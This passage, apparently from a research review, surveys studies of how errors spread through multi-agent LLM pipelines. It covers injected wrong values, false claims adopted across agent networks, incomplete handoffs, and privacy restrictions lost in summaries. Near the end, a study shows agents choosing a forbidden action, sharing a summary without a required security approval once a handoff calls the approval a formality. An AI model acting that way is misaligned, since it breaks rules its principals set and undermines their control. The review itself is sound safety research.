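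With no fault injected, the strict four-stage pipeline lost to one direct call on three of the four models.

| Model | One direct call | Strict four-stage pipeline | Fully re-grounded pipeline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 83.3% | 56.7% | 86.7% |
| Qwen3-8B | 81.7% | 69.2% | 80.8% |
| Phi-4 | 77.5% | 83.3% | 82.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 51.7% | 20.0% | 38.3% |

On Phi-4, the strict pipeline's 5.8-point lead could be due to chance. Full re-grounding brought both Qwen models level with a direct call, but Llama stayed 13 points behind. The three-stage pipeline roughly tied with a direct call on all four models. None of these designs reliably beat a direct call, so the simplest way to avoid a faulty handoff on problems like these is to solve the whole problem in one call.

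A test on much stronger models supports the same conclusion. *The Coordination Tax and the Heterogeneity Dividend* (Zettl and Gosmar, 2026) gave 135 programming tasks to Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, once as a single call and once as a team of planner, coder and reviewer. The team cost 3.22 times as much, took 3.24 times as long and solved no more tasks. When the cheaper Claude Haiku 5.5 took over planning and reviewing, the team's success rate dropped by 6.7 percentage points, and the team still cost more than the single call. Zettl and Gosmar injected no faults, so their results help in deciding whether to build a pipeline but don't show how errors spread through one.

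Both comparisons used tasks that one call can handle. They do not cover work that developers split up because it needs separate tools or permissions, or because it is too long for one prompt.

### Other tasks and other places for the fault

Bu and colleagues also tested six kinds of reasoning task outside mathematics, with 120 problems each. The fault hardly affected true-or-false questions, where Qwen3-14B kept 97.5% of its accuracy. On logical deduction, Phi-4 kept 30% of its accuracy in the strict pipeline, and re-grounding raised this to 93%.

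Results were much worse on grid navigation, which requires a model to keep track of a position. Qwen3-14B solved all of these problems without the fault but only 2.5% with it. Giving the problem back to every later stage raised this only to 22.5%, and Phi-4 reached just 5.8%. The models could do the task, and every later stage had what it needed to redo the work, but they still usually ended up with the wrong answer. A stage can therefore repair only what it can re-derive, and only if it uses the problem instead of relying on the message.

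The prompts may have made this less likely. The prompt for a re-grounded stage still included an instruction that the stage did not have the original problem, followed by the problem itself "for reference". Bu and colleagues disclose this contradiction, which was present in every re-grounded version.

These results all concern one kind of fault, a plausible wrong value, nearly always placed in the first stage. In the strict Qwen3-14B pipeline, accuracy was 20.8% with the fault in the first stage, 20.0% in the second, 32.5% in the third and 1.7% in the fourth, where no later stage could correct it. No one appears to have repeated the experiment on larger models or with thinking switched on. A model that reasons at length might notice more often that the message conflicts with the problem, but that is a guess.

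### The cost of a handoff with no fault

The gap between the strict pipeline and a direct call shows that handoffs can lose accuracy without any injected fault. Bu, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *The Decomposition Tax*, a companion study from the same month, measured this loss on 21 open models with 1 to 24 billion parameters. Each model attempted 200 problems from GSM-Hard and 200 from MATH-500. The experimenters kept the stages, their instructions and the limit on output length the same, and changed only whether the later stages could read the original problem. The "decomposition tax" is

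tax = accuracy with the problem visible − accuracy in the strict pipeline.

The largest loss in the main set of tests was 40.5 points, for gemma-3-12B on MATH-500. The model solved 15.0% of the problems in the strict pipeline and 55.5% when every stage could read the problem. It solved 79.5% in a single call, so letting every stage read the problem closed about five-eighths of the gap between the strict pipeline and a single call. In the same four-stage pipeline, the loss was clear for 17 of 20 models on MATH-500 and 16 of 20 on GSM-Hard.

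Much of it came from the wording of the first stage's instruction, which was to list "the numerical quantities given and exactly what is asked". If a problem says that Ana has 12 more stamps than Ben, who has 30, the list of quantities might read "12, 30", which leaves out who has more. In a three-stage pipeline, the experimenters varied what the first stage had to keep and how it had to write that down. The table gives gemma-3-12B's tax on MATH-500, in points.

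| What the stage had to keep | As prose | As a list |
|---|---|---|
| Quantities and the relationships between them | 4.5 | 7.0 |
| Quantities only | 11.5 | 36.5 |

Asking the stages that wrote lists to state the relationships as well lowered the tax for all nine models tested on MATH-500. This fix adds one clause to a prompt and needs no extra agent.

The study also gives better evidence on where to return the problem. The experimenters built a pipeline whose second handoff lost information, then re-grounded one stage at a time. Re-grounding the stage after the loss beat re-grounding the stage before it on all seven models and both sets of problems. For gemma-3-12B on MATH-500, re-grounding the later stage raised the score by 23.5 points, while re-grounding the earlier stage lowered it by 2.5. The fault experiment did not test an earlier or later stage alone, because the first stage it re-grounded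 was always the one directly after the fault.

Predicting where the loss will occur is harder. Bu and colleagues expected a stage to lose little if its instructions let it reason for itself, and they recorded this prediction before testing it on new pipelines. In one of those pipelines, gemma-3-12B lost 46 points at a stage that was free to reason and 9 at a stage that was not. They rejected the prediction and recommend measuring each stage separately.

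Returning part of the problem also helped less than expected. Restoring half of its words recovered almost none of the tax on the three models tested, and restoring three-quarters recovered between 15% and 40%. In the fault experiment, restoring half of the words had moved Qwen3-14B almost halfway from its result with the problem blanked to its result with the full problem. A shortened request may therefore be a poor substitute for the full one, perhaps because one missing quantity can make a problem unsolvable.

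Both problem sets are mathematical. In the one clean comparison outside mathematics, a task about the last letters of words, the tax was smaller in all four model-pipeline pairings. The strict pipeline withholds earlier messages as well as the problem, so part of the tax may come from the missing history.

For newer models, Bu and colleagues made separate predictions about the size of the accuracy loss and its causes. The predictions about size held. On MATH-500, gemma-4-12B lost 37.0 points, gpt-oss-20B lost 22.5 and Granite-4.1-8B lost 10.0. Their average loss of 23.2 points was smaller than the 33.8 for three older models, but still large. gemma-4-12B solves 86.5% of these problems in a single call, so a capable model can lose many points when its stages pass on too little information.

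The prediction about causes failed. In the older models, the accuracy loss on MATH-500 depended more on what the sending stage had to write than on whether the receiving stage could reason for itself, and the experimenters expected the same of the newer models. But in gemma-4-12B, the sender's instruction accounted for only 1.3 points and the receiver's freedom to reason for 14.3. Re-grounding the stage after the loss still worked best on all three newer models.

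## A false claim that later agents adopt

In the mathematics pipeline, a wrong value stayed a number at every stage. In a pipeline that writes reports, a wrong figure can become a percentage and then part of a sentence explaining why costs rose. *The Hallucination Snowball* (Singh and Pawar, 2026) argues that each change of form makes the error harder to catch, and that checks therefore belong between the agents.

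### From a false cost to a growth rate

The pipeline has four agents. A researcher extracts figures from a company's filings, an analyst calculates changes and ratios, a writer turns these into a short report, and a reviewer checks it. Each later agent reads only the previous agent's output, so the reviewer can check the report for internal consistency but can't compare it with the filings.

In the paper's example, the researcher gives Boeing's cost of goods sold as $71.2 billion, when the true figure is $63.1 billion. The analyst calculates that costs rose 8.3% in a year, the writer attributes the increase to supply-chain disruption, and the reviewer approves the report. If the analyst used the correct figure for the previous year, about $65.7 billion (71.2 / 1.083), then costs actually fell by 4%.

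Someone who sees only "8.3%" can't tell which figures it came from and would need both years' costs to check it. In this example, though, the writer's sentence still includes the $71.2 billion, so anyone with the filing could find the mistake.

Singh and Pawar measured how often errors stay detectable by running the pipeline on 140 questions about company accounts, using GPT-4o-mini for every agent. They inserted 346 false values into the researcher's output, changing dollar amounts by 15% to 40% and percentages by 3 to 12 points. They then had GPT-4o audit each agent's output for the errors without the filings, and used a program to compare the numbers with reference values.

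| Output of | Found by GPT-4o | Found by the program | Found by either |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researcher | 72.0% | 91.9% | 97.7% |
| Analyst | 60.4% | 73.1% | 84.4% |
| Writer | 53.2% | 65.0% | 76.3% |
| Reviewer | 50.9% | 67.1% | 76.3% |

Detection fell most when the analyst turned figures into calculations. In the final reports, neither instrument found 82 of the errors (23.7%). The paper counts these as surviving undetected, but some had probably disappeared, which may explain part of the fall in detection. When Singh and Pawar ran a similar pipeline on Gemini 2.5 Flash with no checks, only 60.7% of the false values remained in the final report, and most of the rest were lost when the writer condensed the analysis.

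### Four states and three escape rates

Singh and Pawar model an error as moving through four states: a raw fact, a derived calculation, part of a narrative, and finally an invisible error in an approved report. The model is a Markov process, so the chance of the next step depends only on the current state. The measured escape rate, the share of errors that the check at a handoff misses, was 24.6% at the first step, 48.3% at the second and 89.3% at the third.

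Multiplying the shares of errors that get past each of the three checks gives the predicted share that get past all of them, 0.246 × 0.483 × 0.893 = 10.6%. In the experiment, 16.2% of the errors remained in the final reports. The paper attributes the difference mainly to changes in how agents wrote the numbers.

That agreement is misleading. Multiplying the escape rates works only if each is measured on the errors that got past the earlier checks, but the paper divides each check's catches by all 346 errors. The first check caught 261 errors, and all three together caught 266. The second and third checks therefore caught only 5 of the 85 errors that the first had missed, whereas the formula assumes they would catch 57%. All three checks ran the same program, so they probably had a common-cause failure from shared weaknesses, such as failing to match 71200 with $71.2 billion.

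The 89.3% figure is also weak evidence of how well a narrative hides an error. By the last check, only 24.6% of the errors were still in the text, so even a perfect check would have missed three-quarters of the original 346. In the earlier experiment, which had no checks between agents, a similar program found 67.1% of the errors in the final reports.

### How sceptical a model can be

A better auditor still misses errors when it cannot see the source filings. Singh and Pawar gave five models the researcher's output, where the errors were still plain numbers, but not the filings. Llama-3-70B found 51.4% of the errors, GPT-4o 72.0%, Gemini 2.5 Flash 72.5%, DeepSeek-V3.2 75.7% and Qwen3.5-397B 87.0%. Singh and Pawar call this limit a structural ceiling, because a model without the source can judge only whether a number is plausible. Models other than GPT-4o found 71% to 98% of the false percentages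 but only 49% to 86% of the false dollar amounts, since a large company's costs can be 13% too high without looking odd.

This reasoning fits Bu and colleagues' finding that an inspector without the original problem did not help or did harm. But 87% is the best score among five models, 11 points above the next, and a stronger model might do better. The paper also does not report how often these auditors flagged correct figures, which matters because a model that flagged every number would score 100%. It projects that Qwen would find only 60% to 65% of the errors in a final report, based on the decline measured with other detectors.

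### Checks between the agents

In the proposed defence, a program at each of the three handoffs compares the numbers with reference values, flags those that differ by more than 2%, and attaches a correction for the next agent. Singh and Pawar compared this defence with having no checks and with having a single check after the reviewer. All the agents ran on Gemini 2.5 Flash.

| Result | No checks | Check at the end | Checks between agents |
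|---|---|---|---|
| False values still in the final report | 60.7% | 58.4% | 16.2% |
| Reports free of injected errors | 18.6% | 20.0% | 68.6% |
| Quality score, from 1 to 5 | 4.16 | 4.44 | 3.93 |

The paper concludes that the timing of a check matters more than the method. However, the check at the end only recorded errors, and no agent then corrected the report, so this check could not have reduced the number of errors. A fair test of timing would let the writer correct the errors found in the final check.

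Because the final check changed nothing, the differences between the first two columns are a rough guide to chance variation. Their quality scores differ by 0.28, so it is hard to say how much the checks between agents lower quality. The pipeline with those checks scored 0.51 below the pipeline with a final check but only 0.23 below the one with no checks. The evaluator also scored internal consistency without the filings, so it could not reward a correct figure over a false one. A clearer drawback is that in 87 of the 266 cases where a check caught an error, the next agent removed the wrong value without supplying the right one.

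The checks also used the right answers from the dataset. A product that can look up a company's filing could do something similar, but many claims have no such reference. Singh and Pawar recommend putting the first check after the researcher, but they didn't test that check alone, and much of the benefit appeared only after the second check. With all three checks running, 70.2% of the false values were still in the analyst's output, compared with 92.2% without checks. In the writer's output, 24.6% remained with checks and 65.9% without.

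### Adoption, spread and decay

In a mesh, an agent may receive the same false claim from several others that copied it from each other, and receive it again in every round. *From Spark to Fire* (Xie, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) adapts an epidemic model to this situation.

An agent adopts a false claim when its output states or implies the claim, or when its conclusion depends on the claim. The analyst adopts the false Boeing cost of $71.2 billion by calculating 8.3% from it, even if the analyst's output never repeats that figure. An agent that mentions a claim to reject it has not adopted it.

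Write sᵢ(t) for the probability that agent i holds the claim in round t. The spread rate β is the probability that a neighbour holding the claim gets agent i to adopt it in one round. The decay rate δ is the probability that an agent holding the claim drops it. The update rule is

sᵢ(t + 1) = (1 − δ)sᵢ(t) + (1 − sᵢ(t)) × [1 − ∏ⱼ(1 − βsⱼ(t))],

where the product runs over every agent j whose output agent i reads. The first term covers an agent that already holds the claim and keeps it. The second covers an agent that does not hold it yet. Each factor 1 − βsⱼ(t) is the chance that neighbour j fails to pass the claim on, so the expression in square brackets is the chance that at least one neighbour succeeds. This assumes that the neighbours' attempts are independent, which is doubtful when they run on the same model.

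While few agents hold the claim, every s is small. The factor 1 − sᵢ(t) is then close to 1, and the expression in brackets is close to the sum of the separate chances:

sᵢ(t + 1) ≈ (1 − δ)sᵢ(t) + β∑ⱼsⱼ(t).

For all agents together, this becomes

s(t + 1) ≈ [(1 − δ)I + βA]s(t),

where I is the identity matrix and A is a table with a 1 wherever agent i reads agent j and a 0 elsewhere. Applying a matrix again and again eventually multiplies the result by about its largest eigenvalue each time. Here that eigenvalue is 1 − δ + βρ(A), where ρ(A), the spectral radius, is the largest absolute value among the eigenvalues of A. The claim grows if this exceeds 1, which means

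βρ(A) > δ.

*Spectral Methods in Complex Systems* (2025) derives the same kind of threshold for diseases spreading through a network. Another approach, described later, fits a linear model to agents' measured responses instead of giving every link the same rate.

### The threshold in a mesh of five

Xie and colleagues estimated β and δ from teams of five agents over five rounds. In their mesh, each agent reads the other four. *Epidemics models in Networks* (2025) shows that a network in which every node has k neighbours has a spectral radius of k, so ρ(A) = 4 for this mesh. With the fitted values β = 0.37 and δ = 0.025, βρ(A) is 1.48, about 59 times δ, and the growth factor 1 − δ + βρ(A) is 2.455.

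Counting agents gives the same number. Suppose one agent starts with the claim. After one round, it still holds the claim with probability 0.975, and each of the other four has adopted it with probability 0.37, so the expected number of holders is 0.975 + 4 × 0.37 = 2.455. The full update rule gives 3.89 after two rounds and 4.62 after three, with growth slowing as fewer agents are left to adopt the claim. At this β, the number of holders would still grow early on even if agents dropped the claim after every round (δ = 1), because the first holder would pass it to an expected 4 × 0.37 = 1.48 others, which is more than 1.

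The table gives the fitted values for three topologies. The spectral radii follow from the way the agents were connected.

| Topology | β | δ | ρ(A) | βρ(A) | Agents holding the claim at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Star, with a hub and four others | 0.670 | 0.000 | 2 | 1.34 | 100% |
| Mesh | 0.370 | 0.025 | 4 | 1.48 | 98.2% |
| Chain | 0.920 | 0.005 | 0 | 0 | 92.0% |

### Why the threshold fails for a chain

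At the end of the chain, 92% of the agents held the claim, although according to the threshold a claim should not spread there, since 0 is less than 0.005.

The zero arises because a chain has no loops. The entries of A count the one-step routes between agents, the entries of A² count the two-step routes, and so on. A chain of five agents has no route longer than four steps, so A⁵ contains only zeros, which means every eigenvalue of A is zero. *Trophic structure predicts seizure propagation in brain network models* (2026) proves that this holds for every directed network without loops, including the cable-pricing system and many other workflows that run once from start to finish.

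The threshold describes the long run. A claim does eventually die out in a chain, because an agent that drops the claim can't get it back from later agents. But at a decay rate of 0.005, an agent keeps the claim for 200 rounds on average, and the experiment lasted five. The update rule itself predicts the spread correctly. If the first agent starts with the claim, the fifth holds it with probability 0.92⁴ = 0.72 after four rounds and 0.97 after five.

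*The Connection between Non-normality and Trophic Coherence in Directed Graphs* (Drysdale and Johnson, 2024) describes the same behaviour in epidemics. On a network with few or no loops, an infection can reach most of the system and then disappear. A pipeline delivers its answer as soon as the last agent has finished, so a false claim can affect that answer even if it would later have died out.

Xie and colleagues do not work out the threshold for a chain. They describe the ratio βρ(A)/δ as a heuristic for early analysis, not a calibrated prediction of risk. They note that it becomes unstable when δ is close to zero, and recommend using the inequality instead. But if δ is zero, the inequality holds for any topology with a loop and any β above zero, so it shows only whether a loop exists. Niu, Shu and Zhao (2026) present a similar model in *Reliability-Contagion Feasibility in LLM Multi-Agent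 Networks*, but they state its main threshold only for networks where every agent can reach every other, which excludes chains.

### What the fitted rates measure

Decay rates near zero do not establish that agents almost never abandon false claims, because the claim in this experiment was a meaningless random codeword that agents had no reason to reject. The experimenters counted an agent as holding the claim if its output contained the exact codeword, even though the definition of adoption excludes mere repetition. Once all five agents had the codeword, the experimenters counted them as keeping it for the remaining rounds, so the fit excluded any later decay.

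The close match between the model and the data is weak evidence too, because Xie and colleagues chose two parameters to fit four points on each average curve. When they fitted the model to runs with meaningful false claims, the decay rates were again between 0 and 0.02, so agents seldom dropped those claims either. The fit was looser, with a mean squared error of 0.029, or a typical miss of about 17 percentage points.

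Xie and colleagues interpret the spread rate, β, as the agents' susceptibility, separate from the topology, but it falls from 0.92 in the chain to 0.37 in the mesh. Niu and colleagues' model suggests one possible reason. If each sender divides a fixed amount of influence among its recipients, adding links makes each link weaker, and the threshold no longer depends on the number of links.

Niu and colleagues also tested six agents running on Grok 4.3. When they increased each agent's neighbours from two to five, the average number that immediately adopted a false claim rose from 0.67 to 1.67, a third of the neighbours each time. But the prompts gave a reliability score for every source, and the model followed those scores in all 420 decisions. The constant share therefore came from the design, and the experiment shows only that more links expose more agents to the claim.

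### Errors at the hub and at a leaf

Xie and colleagues next tested six agent frameworks with a meaningful error. They put an outdated notice about a data source into the first agent's instructions. In five of the frameworks, every agent adopted the error. In the sixth, LangChain, an average of 89.2% did. The error spread even in teams that included a reviewer.

In two star-shaped frameworks, researchers compared an error in the hub, the agent that coordinates the others, with an error in a leaf, one of the workers.

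| Framework | Infection rate from the hub | Infection rate from a leaf | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| LangGraph | 100% | 9.7% | 10.3 |
| CrewAI | 100% | 15.9% | 6.3 |

The linear model predicts that in a star with three workers, like these, an error in the hub should start with only √3 ≈ 1.7 times the effect of an error in a worker. The larger ratios observed may partly reflect how often the workers took part. One worker is 25% of a four-agent team, so if the infection rate is the share of agents that adopted the claim, even the faulty worker must often have failed to state it. LangGraph's supervisor decides which worker to call, and it may not have called the faulty one.

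These results qualify the case for a central agent. A hub can filter out its workers' mistakes, as the judge did in Huang and colleagues' experiment, but its own mistakes go straight to all the other agents. A later section covers studies that measure this influence more directly by making one node fail at a time.

Xie and colleagues also claim that errors become harder to reverse as work proceeds. The number of rounds containing the error rose from 1.0 when they intervened at step 2 to 3.9 at step 6. A late correction therefore has more rounds to fix, but this number would rise with any delay, and it does not show that late corrections fail more often.

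### Recording where each claim came from

The paper's defence is a program that intercepts every message between agents. It splits each message into single claims and keeps a lineage record of each claim, including which agent made it, which claims it depends on and whether anything has confirmed it. The program lets through new claims that follow from confirmed ones. If a claim contradicts a confirmed one, the program returns it to the sender with the evidence and a request to rewrite it. It treats the rest as uncertain.

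The defence has three modes, which differ in how they treat uncertain claims. The lightest mode forwards them with a warning tag. The intermediate mode verifies only those from influential agents, such as a summariser or decision-maker. The strictest mode verifies every uncertain claim, using GPT-4o-mini and a collection of facts that the researchers assembled.

Xie and colleagues tested these modes on three frameworks, inserting one false claim into each run. The table compares the modes with asking each agent to review its own messages. A result is usable if it completes the task without adopting the false claim.

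| Method | Final result free of the claim | Usable result | Tokens per usable result | Seconds per usable result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-review | 32% | 32% | 12,749 | 92 |
| Lineage, cheapest mode | 89% | 88% | 21,227 | 150 |
| Lineage, intermediate mode | 93% | 91% | 30,844 | 180 |
| Lineage, strictest mode | 94% | 93% | 57,610 | 218 |

According to the paper's abstract, the defence prevents final infection in at least 89% of runs. That figure is the average for the least strict mode, and results vary widely between frameworks and claims. With LangGraph and one persuasively worded claim, that mode succeeded in only 58.3% of runs. With another, all three modes succeeded in 76.7%, so stricter verification did not help.

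The usable-result column shows whether a pipeline that kept the claim out still worked. AGrail, a competing safeguard that accepts or blocks whole messages, kept the claim out of 79% of final results but left only 11% usable. Sending back a single bad claim apparently disrupts the pipeline less than blocking the whole message.

Removing parts of the strictest mode showed that detection barely helps unless something acts on it. With detection but no blocking or rewriting, only 3.1% of final results were free of the claim, compared with 2.2% without any defence, and token use rose from 7,365 to 34,991 per run. The check at the end of Singh and Pawar's pipeline had the same weakness.

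The threshold is a poor guide to the defence's success. In LangGraph, the strictest mode cut β from 0.42 to 0.04 and the final share of agents holding the claim from 80% to 4%. But because δ was 0, βρ(A) still exceeded δ and the threshold predicted growth. Growth of 7% a round has little effect in a short run, so the size of the growth rate matters more than whether it is above zero.

The lineage record can also introduce errors. If the program wrongly confirms a false claim, it will treat a later correction as a contradiction and send it back. In a test on labelled claims, GPT-4o-mini accepted 20.5% of those that did not follow from the evidence. The small specialised model that Xie and colleagues used for the first screening accepted 2.3%.

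The cheapest mode also depends on agents heeding the warning tags, and the evidence that they do is mixed. Kwon (2026), in *Manufactured Confidence*, found that agents ignored an "unverified" tag on stored memories but discounted most claims that kept their tentative wording. In *Confidence Laundering in Agent Systems* (2026), by contrast, passing on a signal of uncertainty made later components less overconfident in every model tested. Xie and colleagues removed parts only from the strictest mode, so their results don't show how much the tags contributed.

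Recording a claim's source, evidence and status without verifying the claim can keep agents from embellishing it, but doesn't stop them from passing it on. Cao and Dou (2026), in *Tracking and Limiting Unsupported Claim Propagation in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, passed unsupported claims through five-agent chains of small open models, with or without such a record. When every agent used the same model, 62.7% of the claims still had their original meaning at the end without the record, and 97.0% did with it. In a chain of five different models, the figures were 31.3% and 95.7%. Some of the difference may come from the format, since agents with the record returned the claim in a separate field, which makes it easier to copy.

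In the mixed chain, the fourth model, Mistral 7B, returned the complete record for only 64.6% of claims. The fifth model scored 99.9%, but only for copying the record it received, which may already have been incomplete.

An agent can influence later agents without stating a claim that could be recorded. In *Upstream Influence, Downstream Re-Anchoring in LLM Agent Chains* (2026), agents read a coordinated set of social-media comments that shifted their judgements. Later agents inherited part of the shift, although the messages between agents almost never repeated the comments' content. Hiding the comments from the later agents cut the shift by 54% over two handoffs, so limiting what agents could read helped in that experiment, while a record of their claims would have shown almost no sign of the influence.

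## Information lost between agents

An omission is harder for a reviewer to catch than a false claim because it leaves nothing in the message to check. In the cable-pricing system, an analyst who receives the length without the words "two runs" has no reason to ask how many runs there are. To notice the omission, the analyst would need either the plan or a list of what the message should contain.

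### Messages that arrive incomplete

In October 2026, Zhou and colleagues compared incomplete messages with other communication faults. They list seven faults a receiving agent can encounter. A message may arrive late, never arrive, arrive more than once, be out of order or out of date, have a changed meaning, break the agreed format, or be unreadable or missing required content.

Their main experiment used 100 tasks from online shopping, website administration, Reddit, software repair and office work. The agents ran on DeepSeek V4 Flash, Qwen3.8-27B or Qwen3.5-9B. A program between the agents altered or blocked each chosen message before the receiver read it. In the table, "results" are the evidence that a worker agent sends for checking or for the final decision. A failure counts as silent if the pipeline neither rejected the message nor stopped.

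| Fault | What the experimenters did | Share of failures that were silent |
|---|---|---|
| Lost request | Blocked the worker's instructions | 2.3% |
| Lost results | Blocked the worker's results | 0% |
| Missed deadline | Delayed the results past their deadline | 0% |
| Outdated results | Replayed an old message | 10.0% |
| Altered results | Changed the meaning but kept the message readable | 26.3% |
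| Incomplete results | Removed required content but kept the message valid | 76.2% |

Overall, 20.7% of the failures were silent, and incomplete results caused more than two-thirds of those. If part of a message is missing, the next agent reads the rest and continues, whereas a message that never arrives usually stops the next step from running, and the software registers a problem.

On some tasks, the study counted a run as a failure if the required evidence did not reach the final decision, even when the answer was correct. In one Reddit task, for example, the pipeline gave the right answer, but the run failed because the verifier had accepted a message that lacked three required fields. The failure figures therefore overstate how often a user would receive a wrong answer, although a correct answer without its evidence is hard to trust.

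### Lost, late, repeated and altered messages

Average failure rates differed little between faults, from 73.4% for missed deadlines to 85.5% for incomplete results, partly because two of the three topologies failed almost every time. With a fault present, the plain chain succeeded in 3.3% of runs and the hierarchy in 3.2%, compared with 53.0% for the chain with an extra branch. The main experiment tested only delays that missed a deadline, so it doesn't show how much harm shorter delays do.

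Zhou and colleagues tested repeated messages only in a smaller study of repairs. Without protection, every run with a duplicated or lost message failed. Resending lost messages and ignoring duplicates raised success to 100%. The tasks differed from those in the table, so the result doesn't show that duplication is worse than the faults listed there.

The most harmful fault depended on the task. In the branched chain, altered results caused 99.6% of shopping runs and 3.1% of software-repair runs to fail. Incomplete results caused 53.0% of shopping runs and all software-repair runs to fail. In the shopping tasks, the agent might already have completed the purchase or other action before the fault, whereas the software-repair tasks needed explicit evidence for the final decision.

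The damage also depended on whether the pipeline could get the information again. In 110 website-administration runs on DeepSeek V4 Flash, the experimenters blocked a tool's result before it reached the agent. The agent later obtained another table in 82 of these runs, and 74 of those succeeded. The other 28 runs all failed. When the experimenters instead blocked the final handoff of evidence in the same tasks, after the agents had finished using their tools, all 110 runs failed.

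A branch that adds an extra route can replace this second chance. When the final handoff was lost, adding the branch fixed 584 runs that had failed in the plain chain and broke none that had succeeded. The branch made almost no difference when the loss occurred before the evidence reached it.

The branch barely reduced silent failures, which occurred in 17.6% of runs in the plain chain and 16.6% with the branch. Most of the remaining failures involved incomplete or altered results. To catch these, Zhou and colleagues added a check that compares a message with a list of required evidence and fetches the evidence again if something is missing or inconsistent. In one test of corrupted evidence, the check rescued all 18 chain runs when only the first handoff was corrupted, but none when the same fault also corrupted the replacement.

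### Links that nobody built

Sometimes an agent can't pass on information because the workflow has no channel to the agent that needs it. Gong and colleagues (October 2026) looked for facts that one agent had found and another needed but never received. Every agent in their workflows could read the user's request, so the missing facts were always ones another agent had retrieved or worked out.

Of 28,560 extra links tested in workflows running on GPT-4o-mini, 613 (2.1%) delivered a fact that the receiver lacked and then used. In 315 of these cases, the two agents were on separate branches, like the flight and visa agents in the travel example. In the other 298, a chain of agents already connected them, but the agents in between had dropped the fact when they rewrote the messages.

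The 2.1% includes only gaps that the new message closed. In a separate test on web-tool tasks, judges looked for any needed fact that the receiver lacked, and a randomly chosen link would have bridged such a gap 41% of the time. The estimate therefore depends heavily on what counts as a gap.

Adding every possible link between agents caused new errors. On 230 web-tool requests, it reduced the number that the workflow handled completely from 91 to 79, because an agent that receives more messages can replace its own correct conclusion with another agent's wrong one. Gong and colleagues' method, SPLICE, instead identifies the requests that the workflow probably handled badly. It adds one link, reruns the affected agents, and uses a small trained model to choose between the old and new answers. This raised the number handled completely to 103, at 1.44 times the original cost.

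Over half of SPLICE's gain came from having a second attempt to choose from, rather than from the missing information. The workflow's average tool-call score rose from 0.635 to 0.686 with SPLICE, but rerunning the same agents without a new message raised it to 0.667. SPLICE also raised scores by 2.8 to 5.1 points on three other benchmarks with four newer models, including DeepSeek-V3.2 and Qwen3.7-Max.

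### Restrictions that a short summary drops

An agent can also lose information when it summarises its work for the next one. In *Facts Without Rules* (August 2026), Wang, Goyal and colleagues found that short summaries tend to keep facts but drop restrictions on their use. For example, a summary might say that someone can't attend a meeting because of an appointment with an immigration lawyer, but omit the instruction to leave the appointment out of the final note.

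The study used 36 invented workplace scenarios, with an average of two restrictions each. Models wrote handoffs in several formats, then under limits of 40 and 25 words. Another model scored each restriction and each fact from 0 (absent) to 1 (preserved), with 0.75 for a paraphrase and 0.35 for a weakened version.

| Model | Restrictions, no strict limit | Restrictions, 40 words | Restrictions, 25 words | Facts, 25 words |
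|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 0.954 | 0.919 | 0.690 | 0.997 |
| DeepSeek-R1-32B | 0.880 | 0.774 | 0.580 | 0.972 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.915 | 0.711 | 0.557 | 0.977 |

With the 25-word limit, 25% to 39% of the restrictions disappeared completely, but none of the facts did. An unnamed flagship model showed the same pattern, scoring 0.526 for restrictions and 0.983 for facts, so a stronger model may not solve the problem.

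The restrictions most often lost were notes about whose information it was, such as "Alex told me this privately". With the 25-word limit, these scored 0.285 on GPT-5-mini and 0.075 on DeepSeek-R1-32B. Expressions of uncertainty, such as "not confirmed", scored 0.482 and 0.375, and when they are lost, the next agent may mistake a guess for an established fact. Limits on who could receive the information survived better, at 0.806 and 0.815, as did explicit bans on disclosure, at 0.865 and 0.675.

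These scores don't directly measure leaks of private information. The "facts" in the table are the harmless ones that the next agent needs, such as the time when someone is unavailable. A summary that leaves out both the lawyer's appointment and the instruction to keep it private loses a point for the instruction, even though it can't leak the appointment. The scenarios also averaged only 29 words. But when Wang and colleagues repeated the measurement on 493 examples from another dataset, PrivacyLens, restrictions scored only 0.28 under compression.

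To measure leaks, the researchers put the private information in the handoff and varied the wording of the restriction. The table gives the number of final outputs, out of 48, in which a program found the private information.

| Restriction in the handoff | GPT-5-mini | DeepSeek-R1-32B | Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 44 | 38 | 35 |
| "Use discretion" | 35 | 24 | 18 |
| "Please consider not disclosing" | 6 | 5 | 2 |
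| A statement that the information is confidential | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| "Do not disclose", naming the information | 2 | 2 | 1 |

A general call for caution helped only a little, but even a polite request not to disclose the information prevented most leaks. A summary that makes a specific restriction vague can therefore do nearly as much harm as one that deletes it. Later agents can't be relied on to restore the restriction, since only three of 40 handoffs written from material without one contained any language limiting the use of the private information.

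Telling the summarising model to keep the restrictions had mixed results. Without a strict word limit, this raised DeepSeek-R1-32B's score from 0.781 to 0.949, but GPT-5-mini's fell from 0.976 to 0.959. With a word limit, labelling the restrictions as instructions instead of context changed the scores by no more than about 0.07 in either direction.

Wang and colleagues also had a program delete forbidden phrases from the handoff. The exact phrases no longer appeared in the final outputs, but two outside annotators agreed that 10 of 130 outputs still revealed the information in other words. Attaching a list of permitted audiences to each fact reduced leaks to zero on GPT-5-mini and DeepSeek-R1-32B, though the experimenters wrote the lists by hand from the correct answers.

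A model can disobey a restriction that it has received, which is a different problem from omission. A single GPT-5-mini agent that received the original material with its restrictions intact still leaked private information in 20 of 48 outputs.

### A missing approval that becomes a formality

*When "Must" Becomes "Maybe"* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, August 2026) studies this problem in handoffs. In its main example, company policy requires a security review before anyone shares a vendor summary outside the company. A reviewing agent finds that the security approval is missing. The handoff still mentions the approval but describes it as a formality that someone can complete later and that should not hold up the deadline. The next agent acknowledges that the approval is missing and asks to send the summary anyway.

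The handoff still contains the information about approval, so a search for the word "approval" would find nothing wrong. Sun and colleagues call this semantic availability. But the information no longer prevents the agent from sending the summary, so the handoff has lost what they call operational preservation, which means keeping the forbidden action conditional on meeting the requirement. They break such a requirement, or blocker, into four parts: a statement that the action must stop, what is missing, who can provide it, and what to do in the meantime.

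The main experiment had 1,296 runs on six configurations of five models, including DeepSeek V4 Pro, Qwen3.5-397B and GPT-5.4-mini. In every run, the reviewing agent had correctly identified the blocker. A model then wrote a handoff under one of several conditions, and an agent that could not see the full policy chose an action from a list.

| How the blocker was handed on | Blocker weakened or lost | Forbidden action chosen |
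|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 0% | 0% |
| Left for the next agent to resolve | 76.7% | 60.8% |
| With repeated assurances of low risk | 76.4% | 33.3% |
| Placed after an existing plan | 65.3% | 29.2% |
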